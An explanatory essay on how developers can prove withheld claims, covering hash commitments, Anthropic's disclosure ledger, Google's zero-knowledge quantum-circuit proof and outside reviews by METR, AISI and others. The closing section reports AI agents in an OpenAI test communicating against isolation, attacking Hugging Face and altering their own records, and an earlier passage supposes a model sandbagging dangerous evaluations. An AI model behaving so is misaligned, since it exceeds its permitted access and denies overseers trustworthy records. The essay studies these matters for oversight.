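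In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a 24-year-old mathematician serving in the French army, sent the French Academy of Sciences a sealed manuscript about an equation for quantities that change randomly over time. He killed himself that June as German troops approached. The academy opened the manuscript in May 2000, with his family's consent. Mathematicians found that he had worked out part of a theory that Kiyosi Itô developed independently from 1942 onwards. People now use the theory to price financial options, among other things.

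For 60 years the unopened letter proved only that Doeblin had deposited something in 1940, and only to people who trusted the academy's register and seals. They couldn't tell from it whether the mathematics was right or important. Opening it gave Doeblin the credit, but long after Itô and others had to redo the work. A sealed warning has the same drawback, because nobody can take precautions against a danger described in a closed envelope. A developer that wants to protect people still has to warn them openly, and can use the sealed document only to support the warning.

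### How a hash replaces the envelope

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value. In April 2026 Anthropic used SHA-3-224, which produces 224 bits, usually written as 56 characters. The same file always gives the same value, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its value.

A cryptographic commitment is a short published value that fixes a hidden document, so that its author can reveal it later but not change it. If *m* is the document, *r* a long random number and *H* the hash function, the commitment is

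$$C = H(r, m)$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Commit:** the author chooses *r* and computes *C*.
2. **Publish:** the author makes *C* public and keeps *r* and *m* secret.
3. **Reveal:** the author later publishes *r* and *m*.
4. **Check:** anyone can compute *H(r, m)* and compare it with *C*.

A commitment is *hiding* if outsiders can't learn anything useful about the document from *C*. It is *binding* if the author can't produce a different document that gives the same *C*.

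The random number *r* keeps outsiders from working out the hashed statement by testing guesses. Suppose a developer hashes the sentence "There is a serious flaw in [file name]" without *r*, and the file is one of a million. An attacker can hash all million versions in about a second on an ordinary computer and see which one matches. If the developer adds a 128-bit random number, the attacker has to try about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> numbers for each version.

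Commitments would have been useful during the 2008 dispute over a DNS flaw. Flake could have published a commitment to his guess in July and opened it on 6 August, when Kaminsky gave his talk. He would have received credit for the guess without helping attackers. But a commitment from Kaminsky would have done little to persuade Ptacek, who doubted that the flaw was new but not that Kaminsky had a file describing it.

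### Who vouches for the date

A hash contains no date, and anyone can set a computer's clock back, so an author also needs evidence of when they made the commitment. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, 1991) proposed a method in which the author sends only the hash to a timestamping service, so the service never sees the document. The service returns a signed certificate with the time and a link to the previous certificate it issued.

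The links make it hard for even a dishonest service to backdate a document. If it inserted a false certificate into last year's sequence, the next customer's certificate would still point to the original one. Haber and Stornetta later founded a company that published a hash summarising its recent certificates in the classified advertisements of the New York Times. The company would have had to alter every copy of the newspaper to falsify the record.

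A developer that publishes a hash on its own website could change the page later. But once outsiders have saved copies, readers no longer have to trust the developer about when the hash was published.

### Opening only the correct prediction

Even a secure commitment can mislead. Someone who wants to seem able to predict ten coin tosses can commit separately to each of the 1,024 possible sequences and open only the right one. A listener who knows only about that commitment will think the chance of a lucky guess was 1 in 1,024. Similarly, a developer could commit to 1,000 different predictions about dangerous abilities and reveal only the one that came true.

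A developer can also commit to a worthless file. Nobody can tell from the hash whether the file contains a shopping list or an attack on a bank, and if the developer never has to reveal the file, nobody will find out.

A numbered public list of commitments exposes the first trick, because listeners can see that the successful prediction was one of 1,000. A fixed reveal date helps with the worthless file, since the developer must either open it or visibly fail to. Listeners also need a running count of unopened commitments, because 20 impressive documents are not strong evidence if the developer has left 980 others closed past their reveal dates.

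Most of the credibility a hash adds comes from its reveal date. The earlier listener gives a claim a 43% chance of being true, and a hash without a date shouldn't change that, because a developer with no finding can publish one just as easily. If 90% of developers with a finding would accept a date but only 30% of those without a finding would risk it, a hash with a date raises the listener's estimate to 69%.

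If a developer doesn't reveal a hashed document by the promised date, how far the listener's belief should fall depends on how often honest developers are late. If they miss 5% of their dates, belief should fall from 69% to 10%. If they miss 30%, it should fall only to 40%. A developer that allows itself many exceptions therefore loses less belief when it misses a date, but its promises are also worth less.

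### Anthropic's 15 hashes

The hashes that Carlini and colleagues published in April cover 15 documents. Seven are reports on flaws and eight are "proofs of concept", programs that demonstrate an attack. Under the 135-day promise, Anthropic is to replace each hash with a link to the document.

Outsiders can rule out one possibility that Carlini and colleagues left open, that the files are empty. The SHA-3-224 hash of an empty file is a known value that begins 6b4e0342, and it isn't among the 15 hashes, though the files could still contain anything else. Anyone can run this check because Carlini and colleagues hashed the documents directly, apparently without adding a random number. Omitting the random number is probably safe for a long report or a program, because nobody could guess its exact text.

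Until Anthropic reveals the files behind the hashes, the hashes prove only that it had some files, not that those files describe flaws. Some readers thought they proved more. In a FreeBSD forum thread, *Two more FreeBSD security fixes out of Anthropic Claude*, someone wrote that the hashes were there "to prove they were already known at time of writing", where "they" means further flaws in FreeBSD.

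Carlini and colleagues also gave a wrong reason why Anthropic couldn't cheat. They said they were relying on *pre-image resistance*, which means that nobody can find a file that produces a published hash. This keeps the documents secret. They added that "for similar reasons" Anthropic couldn't later reveal a different document with the same hash. But a dishonest author would prepare two files with the same hash before publishing it, then reveal whichever file was more convenient. Preventing this requires *collision resistance*, which means that nobody can find any two files with the same hash.

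Collisions are easier to find because each new file's hash might match that of any earlier file. With SHA-3-224, finding a file with a given hash takes about 2<sup>224</sup> attempts, while finding two files with the same hash takes about 2<sup>112</sup>. At a billion billion attempts a second, finding such a pair would still take around 160 million years, so Anthropic's conclusion was correct although its explanation was wrong.

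In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger announced that they had predicted the winner of the 2008 American presidential election, and published a hash of their prediction. They had used MD5, an old and weak hash function, to prepare 12 documents that each named a different winner but all had the same hash. Nobody has a practical way to recover an unknown file from its MD5 hash, so their secret was safe, but the hash didn't commit them to any one of the 12 predictions. A numbered list of their published hashes wouldn't have exposed the trick, because they published only one.

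### How many Anthropic has opened

As of 17 July 2026, Anthropic had replaced none of the 15 hashes in its post with a document, so outsiders had nothing to check against them. It is harder to tell whether any were late, because the post doesn't say when Anthropic reported the 15 flaws, and outsiders can't work out most of the deadlines without those dates. A hash could have been overdue that day only if Anthropic had reported the flaw by 3 March, about a week after its staff first had the model.

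One hash, for a report on a critical flaw in a cryptography library, had stayed closed longer than it apparently needed to. The flaw became public on the morning of the announcement. Anthropic's usual wait of 45 days after a patch would have ended around 22 May, eight weeks before 17 July. The promised limit of 135 days may not have passed, and Anthropic may have been slow to update a web page, but revealing the report would have been an easy way to show that the system worked.

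Some flaws that have since become public resemble the descriptions in the April post:

| What the hashes cover | Number of hashes | Published flaws that may match |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on web browsers | 2 | None obvious |
| A program that keeps cloud customers apart | 1 | A flaw in Firecracker |
| Taking full control of a computer from an ordinary account | 6 | Two linked flaws in FreeBSD, and two in Linux |
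| Bypassing a phone's lock screen | 1 | None obvious |
| Crashing an operating system remotely | 1 | None obvious |
| Cryptography libraries | 3 | Certificate flaws in wolfSSL and Botan |
| A logic error in the Linux kernel | 1 | None obvious |

None of these matches is confirmed. The wolfSSL and Botan flaws both roughly fit the description of the report that became public on 7 April, which shows how weakly a verbal description commits an author to a particular report. A hash would identify the right report, but only if it were checked against the exact file. If Anthropic published the right report with one extra space at the end, the check would fail.

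### A ledger of thousands

The dashboard that Anthropic started in May has many more commitments, 7,349 by November. These commitments use a longer hash, SHA-3-512, and the dashboard contains no reference to the 15 hashes from April, so opening its entries doesn't fulfil the earlier promise.

The ledger follows much of the advice about public lists. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding. Each hidden document includes Claude's severity rating at the time, so the company can't quietly lower the rating later. Every dated version of the dashboard also carries a hash of its figures, which lets anyone who saved an earlier copy detect changes.

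The ledger's dates are weak evidence. In May, Anthropic wrote that the ledger made it possible to prove a finding's "existence and commitment date" without revealing its content. By November, it was warning that the "date committed" came from its own records and could be earlier than the date it computed or first listed the hash.

Anthropic's *ANT-2026-5DFBSQR9 · freebsd/freebsd-src*, an opened entry on the two linked FreeBSD flaws, gives a commitment date of 19 March. The hidden document, now public, contains a creation time of 14 May, so Anthropic can't have computed this hash until almost two months after the stated date. The stated commitment time matches the discovery time in the document to the minute. FreeBSD's developers released a patch on 20 April, more than three weeks before the document existed in this form.

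"Committed" in this ledger can therefore refer to something Anthropic wrote in its own database, which is the kind of evidence a commitment was supposed to replace. This doesn't mean that Anthropic invented the discovery. According to the same page, it reported the flaws to FreeBSD on 18 March. FreeBSD could confirm or deny this, and its acknowledgement would be better evidence than the hash.

The entry also shows that a hash covers only the document's contents. The report mentions accompanying attack programs, but the field for a program's hash is empty. Anthropic could therefore change the programs without anyone detecting it from this commitment.

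The rules for withdrawn entries leave another gap. If Anthropic edits a finding's details, the finding gets a new hash and the company marks the old one as withdrawn. An entry withdrawn before its reveal shows only a hash and a date. Outsiders can count such entries, but they can't tell a harmless correction from a serious mistake. Anthropic could largely solve this by publishing withdrawn documents too, once it was safe to do so.

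The ledger also includes only findings that Anthropic has selected to report. The tens of thousands of candidates left out have no public commitments, so opening every entry would still not reveal the model's false-alarm rate.

### Deadlines that can move

In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity checked in June whether Anthropic was opening its entries on time. He found 27 fixed findings with published details. Ten others had passed 90 days without being revealed, and 168 more would reach that point in the next 30 days, a period he called "the real test".

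Garrity also found that Anthropic's policy made lateness hard to define. According to one passage, the company aims to share details after 90 days or when a patch appears, whichever comes first. According to another, it generally waits 45 days after a patch. The policy also allows a 14-day extension when a maintainer is making progress, and further changes in extenuating circumstances. These exceptions help protect users of unpatched software, but they also make a hash still unopened on day 91 weak evidence of dishonesty.

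Anthropic later added more findings, but in September Garrity noticed that the company had updated the ledger in only two large batches, in May and late August. An entry's reveal date may therefore not be the day the public could first read it. For instance, the FreeBSD entry gives a reveal date of 2 June, when the ledger was apparently not being updated.

Anthropic could keep its safety exceptions and still have a firm date. On day 135 it could either open the document or publish a notice that gives the reason for the delay and a new date, and includes the maintainer's confirmation if the maintainer agrees. Outsiders would then learn something at every deadline, even when the document had to stay secret.

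### What a file can still get wrong

An opened commitment proves that a particular document existed by the time the hash became public. This prevents backdating, an important kind of cheating. A developer that had found nothing by April might find real flaws by August, especially with a better model, and claim to have had them all along. If it had published a hash in April, it couldn't pass off the new flaws as the findings it committed to then.

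The document can still be mistaken, because a matching hash shows only that the text hasn't changed. In the FreeBSD report, the author says he validated both flaws himself but spent less time checking some of the language model's additional explanations, "so there may be some errors". Someone has to run the attack program or examine the code to find out whether the claims are correct. FreeBSD's patch is much better evidence of a real flaw than the matching hash.

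Severity also needs a separate check. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud-computing business, thanked Anthropic for reporting a flaw in Firecracker, a program for running customers' virtual machines, and released a fix. Readers who knew only that the flaw was in Firecracker might overestimate its severity, because it affects only users who have switched on an optional feature, and AWS said none of its own services were affected. If this is the flaw behind the April hash, opening the document would confirm that Anthropic had found it, but readers would still need these details to judge its severity.

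Novelty depends on what other people knew, which the author's own file can't establish. Garrity found 18 revealed flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic may have found these independently and been slow to report them, or it may have found them only after they were patched. A hash published on the day of each discovery would have shown which explanation was right, which a date later copied from Anthropic's own records can't do.

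## Proving a withheld result without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders check one precise fact about a file while the file stays hidden. From a hash alone, they learn nothing about the file until the author reveals it.

Suppose Ann has two balls that are identical except that one is red and the other green. Her friend Ben is colour-blind and doubts that they differ. He shows Ann one in each hand, puts them behind his back, and either swaps them or doesn't. Then he shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. Ann can always tell if the colours differ, but if they are the same she has to guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 correct answers Ben is convinced that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red.

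A zero-knowledge proof has three properties:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the checker.
- **Soundness:** if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of success, here 2<sup>-20</sup>.
- **Zero knowledge:** the checker learns nothing except that the statement is true.

Cryptographers make the third property precise by asking whether the checker could have written the record of the exchange alone. Ben could, because he knows when he swapped the balls and could fill in 20 correct answers himself. A video of the game would convince nobody else, since Ann and Ben could have agreed on the swaps beforehand. A developer that wants to convince the public therefore usually takes its challenges from a hash function instead of a person, so that anyone can check the proof later.

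### Proving that a program has a flaw

Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a program that adds two private numbers and publishes the total. Someone who checks the proof knows that the total was 5, but not whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

To prove that software has a flaw, a developer replaces the addition with the software itself and a test for failure, such as whether the software has written outside its own memory. If *P* is the program, *F* the failure test and *x* the secret input, the developer proves that it knows an *x* for which

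$$F(P, x) = 1$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer publishes *F* and the exact version of *P*.
2. It runs *P* on the secret input in a simulated computer that records every step.
3. Proof software turns the record into equations that hold only if each step follows correctly from the one before and the run ends in failure.
4. The developer publishes a short proof, which anyone can check without *x*.

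The US defence research agency DARPA funded work on such proofs at the companies Trail of Bits and Galois. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) observed that earlier researchers seemed mostly to have tried the idea on flaws that were already public.

Attackers can still learn from the proof which version of which program has a flaw and what kind of failure it causes. In the DNS case, the first outsider to find the flaw from hints like these needed only about two days. A developer could instead prove that at least one of 100 listed programs has a flaw, but then the users of each program would have little idea whether to worry. The maintainers also can't write a patch from the proof, so someone has to send them the details privately.

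Anthropic could have used such proofs in April to show that the attack programs it had hashed worked. The proofs would have suited memory errors best, for the same reason its automatic checks did. To prove a flaw in a login system, Anthropic would first have had to write down exactly who is allowed to log in, and outsiders would have had to agree that it had described the rules correctly.

### Google's hidden circuits

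On 31 March 2026, Google's quantum-computing group announced a result with a zero-knowledge proof. The result concerned elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin, Ethereum and much else. The security of this cryptography depends on the difficulty of working out a private key from a public one. A large enough quantum computer could do this using Shor's algorithm. Nobody has such a computer, but people who need to replace the cryptography want to know how large it would have to be.

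Babbush and colleagues reported two versions of the attack. One needs at most 1,200 logical qubits (error-corrected units, each made from hundreds of physical qubits) and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The other needs at most 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest previously published gate count was about 200 million, so readers could judge the claim's novelty by comparing the numbers.

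The same team had openly published its methods for attacking RSA, another kind of cryptography. This time it withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of quantum operations, because it feared that attackers might use them before people had replaced the vulnerable systems. But Babbush and colleagues also worried that an estimate published without evidence could itself do damage, because a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence. Babbush and Neven (2026) wrote in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had engaged with the US government before publishing, and they urged other research teams to use zero-knowledge proofs too.

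### What Google proved

In their introduction, Babbush and colleagues describe the proof as covering circuits for the whole attack. The formal statements in their appendix cover one step of it, called point addition. The first says that Google has a circuit with a particular hash that

- uses at most 1,175 logical qubits, 2.7 million costly gates and 17 million operations in total, and
- adds points correctly on Bitcoin's curve, secp256k1, for all 9,024 test inputs.

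The second makes the same claim for a circuit with at most 1,425 logical qubits and 2.1 million costly gates.

The whole attack repeats this step 28 times, with some table lookups each time. For the first circuit, the number of gates is therefore at most

$$28 \times (2{,}700{,}000 + 3 \times 2^{16}) \approx 81 \text{ million}$$

This is within the 90 million that Google announced. The formula isn't part of the proof, but it relies on standard methods that any specialist can check.

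Google's estimate that an attack could take nine minutes is much less certain. Babbush and colleagues assumed that a future machine's control system would react in ten microseconds, and added 50% for overhead. At 15 microseconds each, 70 million gates take about 18 minutes. An attacker could do half the work before seeing the victim's public key, which leaves nine minutes. If the control system took 20 microseconds to react, the remaining half would take about 18 minutes, and the proof would still be valid.

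The test inputs came from a random-number generator that used the secret circuit as its starting value, so Google couldn't pick easy ones. If the circuit were wrong on more than 1% of inputs, its chance of passing all 9,024 tests would be at most about 2<sup>-130</sup>. The proof needs this many tests because a cheat could keep making trivial changes to a faulty circuit to get new test inputs. With only 1,000 tests, a circuit that was wrong on 1% of inputs would pass after about 23,000 attempts on average. An error rate below 1% is acceptable because it would make Shor's algorithm fail at most 1% of the time.

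Some readers confused the proof with a bare hash. One commenter on Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* asked how anybody could know that the hash belonged to the circuit Google described. Craig Gidney, one of the paper's authors, replied that the proof ties the hash to the circuit that passed the tests, and the commenter withdrew the objection. Nobody could have given a similar answer about Anthropic's 15 hashes.

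### A forged proof

On 17 April, Trail of Bits published a proof that seemed to beat both of Google's. Trail of Bits claimed a circuit with 1,164 qubits, 8.3 million operations and no Toffoli gates, and Google's original checking software accepted the proof. The result came from bugs that Trail of Bits had found in the program that tested the circuit, not from an advance in quantum computing. The bugs let the company hide about six million gates and use operations that a real quantum computer couldn't perform.

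The cryptography had worked correctly. The forged proof showed that Google's program had run and approved a secret file, which was true, but bugs in the program had made it approve a file it should have rejected. Google fixed the bugs and updated its proof, and Trail of Bits said the bugs didn't affect Google's scientific claims. A count of zero gates was an obvious joke, but somebody who wanted to frighten cryptocurrency owners could have claimed a believable 1.8 million.

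The chance that somebody has found a bug is therefore a much greater concern than the 2<sup>-130</sup> chance of passing by luck. In the earlier example, 18 claims were true and 24 were false. If every true claimant can produce a proof and 5% of false claimants can forge one, about one false claim remains alongside the 18 true ones. A reader's belief in a claim with a proof then rises from 43% to 94%, a large improvement but far short of the certainty that the cryptography alone would imply.

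Trail of Bits found the bugs only because Google had published its testing program with good documentation. If Google had kept that program secret too, outsiders couldn't have known what the proof meant. Even with the program fixed, someone with a large quantum computer could still forge the proof, because it relies on elliptic curves.

### Two months of secrecy

On 1 June, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published similar circuits in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). He reported that they used about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and between 6.5% and 10% fewer Toffoli gates. He tested the circuits on 10,000 random inputs and released his code, so anyone who had doubted Google's proof could now examine a similar circuit.

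The secret had been easy to find. Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, admits that he and his colleagues had explained the key technique in an earlier paper on a different quantum algorithm. They knew that anyone could connect that technique to the withheld circuits, and didn't expect the secret to last the year. He had originally planned to publish the circuits, but others questioned whether that was wise, and he released the proof as a compromise.

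Gidney now thinks the compromise was a mistake, and gives three reasons. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem. Knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. And a violent attacker can learn from the announcement whom to threaten. "We should just publish openly", he concluded. His view deserves some weight because he is criticising his own paper. The first two reasons are strongest for a mathematical result that a clever outsider can rediscover with pen and paper, and weaker for something like the weights of an AI model, which nobody can work out from an announcement.

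The announcement led directly to an open contest in which more than 100 participants and their AI agents tried to improve a point-addition circuit. In *ECDSA.Fail*, Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) scored each circuit by multiplying its number of qubits by its average number of Toffoli gates. By 26 July the best score was about 1.5 billion, half of Google's 3 billion. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-authored both papers, so he helped withhold one set of circuits and then publish better ones.

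The comparison isn't exact, because the contest set a slightly easier task. A version adapted to the full task uses 1,162 qubits and about 1.7 million gates, and gave the correct result for 99.8% of 100,000 random inputs. That is accurate enough for Shor's algorithm, but the circuit would almost certainly fail Google's test, which allowed no errors in 9,024 attempts. Long, Pender and colleagues later compared three circuits on 100,000 fresh inputs in *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026). Repaired circuits still used fewer resources than Google's low-gate limits, but differences in accounting and in the evidence of correctness again ruled out a strict comparison.

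Others had questioned the secrecy from the start. Scott Aaronson, a quantum-computing researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, had never seen anyone announce a new mathematical result this way. It reminded him of the physicists Frisch and Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a chain reaction needed and didn't publish the answer. But the security experts he most respected told him that their field had decades of experience with such questions and that the answer was to publish. Trail of Bits accepted that a proof can show people why they need to act, but said that it can't replace the eventual release of the details, which defenders also use.

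Some commenters on Aaronson's post suspected marketing, and another asked whether Google was just protecting its intellectual property. The proof can't establish Google's motive. Gidney's account suggests that the concern about attackers was sincere, although he is describing his own employer. The two months of secrecy probably prevented no attacks, since nobody had a machine that could run the circuits.

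### Proving how an AI model scored

A developer could use the same method to prove an AI model's test score. It would publish a hash of the model's weights (its parameters), the test questions and the marking rule, then prove that the hidden weights achieve the stated score. Researchers described early versions of such proofs in 2024.

The amount of computation required is a serious obstacle. To make its proof, Google recorded several billion steps of a simulated processor, split them into batches of about four million, proved each batch and combined the results. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations for every word fragment it writes. Even a small test whose answers total 10,000 fragments would need about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations, or 200,000 times the number of steps in a ten-billion-step proof. Proof systems designed for neural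 networks can be more efficient than a general one, but proving a full evaluation of a frontier model would still take an extremely large amount of computation.

Secure hardware avoids most of this overhead because the chip runs the model in the ordinary way. A *trusted execution environment* is a protected part of a computer that runs only approved code and hides its data from the machine's owner. It can sign a statement of which model it ran, on which test and with what result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a developer and an evaluator could use one without showing each other the model or the questions. Some Nvidia chips already have this feature.

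With secure hardware, outsiders have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the secrecy of its signing key. Anyone who extracted the key could sign false results. Scher and Thiergart thought that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. A developer is less powerful, but it may have the chip in its own building for as long as it likes. Scher and Thiergart also pointed out that physical inspection can often replace such technology, so an evaluator could insist on using its own machine.

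Outsiders also need to know that the developer tested the right model. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the evaluated code and weights match the deployed ones. A withheld model has no public version to compare against, but a published hash would at least stop the developer from later testing a weaker model and presenting it as the same one.

### What a computer can't check

A computer can check whether an input crashes a program, but nobody has written a test that determines whether a model would help a novice cause mass harm. Researchers could give the model to one group of novices, withhold it from another and compare their results on a harmless task. A proof could confirm the statistics of that experiment, but not that the participants were novices or that the task was a good substitute for making a weapon.

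A developer would probably prove something simpler, such as a score on a biology exam. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluations is still in its early stages, so many important properties may remain unverifiable even with perfect hardware and the right model. People would still have to judge how much danger an exam score indicates.

Proving a test result also does not fix any flaws in the test. Anthropic could in principle have given a valid proof that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of its Firefox trials, but those trials were run without the browser's sandbox.

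Proving that a danger is absent is harder than proving that it is present. One working attack proves that a model can produce dangerous output, but failed attempts can't prove the opposite, however many there are. Google's random tests were enough because Shor's algorithm tolerates occasional errors. They would be little use for proving that a model never explains how to make a nerve agent, because attackers don't choose their prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards, 9,024 random tests have a 99% chance of finding none that do.

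If a model detected that it was being tested on dangerous biology and deliberately gave wrong answers, the developer could honestly prove that the committed weights had received a low score.

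## Review by outsiders who see the withheld evidence

In a third-party review, someone outside the organisation examines the withheld evidence and publicly reports a judgement. The reviewer can notice problems that a proof would miss, such as a test that measures the wrong thing. Readers still can't see the evidence, so they have to judge the review by how the reviewer and the developer set it up.

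### How a review can fail

A developer that chooses and pays its reviewer can choose a lenient one. CTS Labs paid Trail of Bits to check its claims about AMD's chips, and readers could allow for that only because they knew about the payment. A developer could also hire three reviewers and publish only the most favorable report. In the earlier example, confirmation by a reviewer who wrongly confirms a tenth of false claims raises a listener's belief from 43% to 87%. If three such reviewers err independently, about 27% of false claims would get at least one confirmation, and a published confirmation would then raise belief only to 73%.

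An outside review can mislead readers even if nobody lies. If the developer selects the files, a careful reviewer can confirm every one of them and still be wrong about the files they weren't shown. The review question can also be too narrow. A reviewer asked only whether a set of flaws exists could truthfully say yes, and readers might take this to mean that the flaws are serious.

A developer needs some power to redact an outside reviewer's report, because the evidence may be dangerous. But the developer can also use that power to remove criticism, and readers can't tell which it has done unless the reviewer is free to describe what is missing.

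Finally, the developer may be able to suppress a negative verdict. Suppose half the developers in the example commission a review and publish it only if it is favourable. A listener who hears of no review can't tell whether one took place, and should give the claim a 30% chance of being true. If developers had to publish every verdict, the listener should give a claim the reviewer rejected an 8% chance, and one that nobody had reviewed a 43% chance. Suppression therefore helps developers whose claims were rejected, at the expense of those who haven't had a review.

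### Tests by AISI and reviews by METR

AISI is a government body, so it doesn't need developers' money, but developers choose whether to give it access to models before release, as Seth and Sankarapu note. To test Claude Mythos Preview's ability to attack a simulated network, AISI needed access to the model, but not to Anthropic's training data or internal messages. It had results by mid-April, at most about seven weeks after Anthropic's staff first had the model. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, had only three weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release, according to Delaney and colleagues.

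AISI published success rates, but outsiders without the model couldn't repeat the tests. The tests didn't cover Anthropic's count of software flaws, so the results could hardly contradict it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examines Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report on 20 August and later shared an internal critique of it. METR published its review ten weeks after receiving the report. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought Anthropic was too confident that its tests would reveal harmful aims.

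METR asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including one about the model's written reasoning, which staff monitor for signs of trouble. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, its reasoning becomes a less reliable warning. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. METR also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen Anthropic's answers, to look for contradictions, but had managed only one interview by the time it published.

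Anthropic withheld those answers from the public, along with details of how it trains models and filters their data. METR read the redacted passages and thought Anthropic had good reasons for removing them. It also identified the redactions that mattered to its conclusions, which covered an estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into an earlier model, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR couldn't verify the estimate directly. Anthropic similarly promises in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers Mythos Preview, that reviewers who receive redacted text will comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

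The published version of METR's 2025 review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six and 17 in an earlier draft, partly because Anthropic had fixed some problems in the meantime. The fixes made the report more accurate, but readers who see only the published review may think Anthropic's first attempt was more careful than it was.

METR has since dealt with this by reviewing more than one version. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March drafts of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6.

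METR has also published an unfavourable verdict. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support this. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR rejected Anthropic's argument, but it didn't find that the risk was high. Here too, METR reviewed both the original and the revised text, and it advised readers to start with its review of the original (METR, 2026).

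### A review from public documents

Reviewers can find faults without any secret evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims only if it both understood its own situation and was very good at acting unnoticed, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities. The company clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft near the end.

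The reviewers found that DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm or said which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees would use the model. They also disputed the premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 faulty code cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

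These examples are weaker than they seem because both were accidents, while the safety case concerned deliberate harm. Knight Capital's loss was also well below the $1 billion the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. But the CrowdStrike losses exceeded that threshold, and a deliberate change could presumably do as much damage as an accidental one if nobody caught it in time.

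The lack of access mattered most because the reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case in deciding whether to deploy Gemini or had written it only as research. Someone at the company could have told them in one sentence. Without access, the reviewers also didn't know what else existed, so they couldn't say what DeepMind had withheld.

### The examination of the Hugging Face breach

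In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents, copies of a model working on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

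The three investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which the company had added. They took no payment but used around $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI originally offered them two days at its offices. The investigators spent six there, over three visits, because they kept finding that their data might be incomplete.

| Visit | Agent transcripts available | Share of the agents' activity covered |
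|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The investigators had a nearly complete copy of the messages the agents had sent one another. To measure the gap in the transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to an agent. After OpenAI supplied more transcripts, they could match 99 out of a new sample of 100. A reviewer of software flaws could do something similar by asking maintainers which reports they had received and checking that the developer's files included them.

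The extra visits changed the findings as well as the confidence in them. The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had altered small parts of their own records. They found such alterations in about 7% of the transcripts. All the cases they found were obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

Wijk and colleagues read the agents' unedited reasoning and interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted.

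Most transcripts ran to many millions of tokens. A person would need about 150 hours to read three million tokens, or a little over two million words, so reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take nearly 100 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

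Their findings agree with OpenAI's account on several points. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model that the company never intended to release, and the investigators estimated that this model accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The transcripts supported this, and Hugging Face reported that it had cut off access that day. Hugging Face's report is the most useful of these because it came from outside OpenAI.

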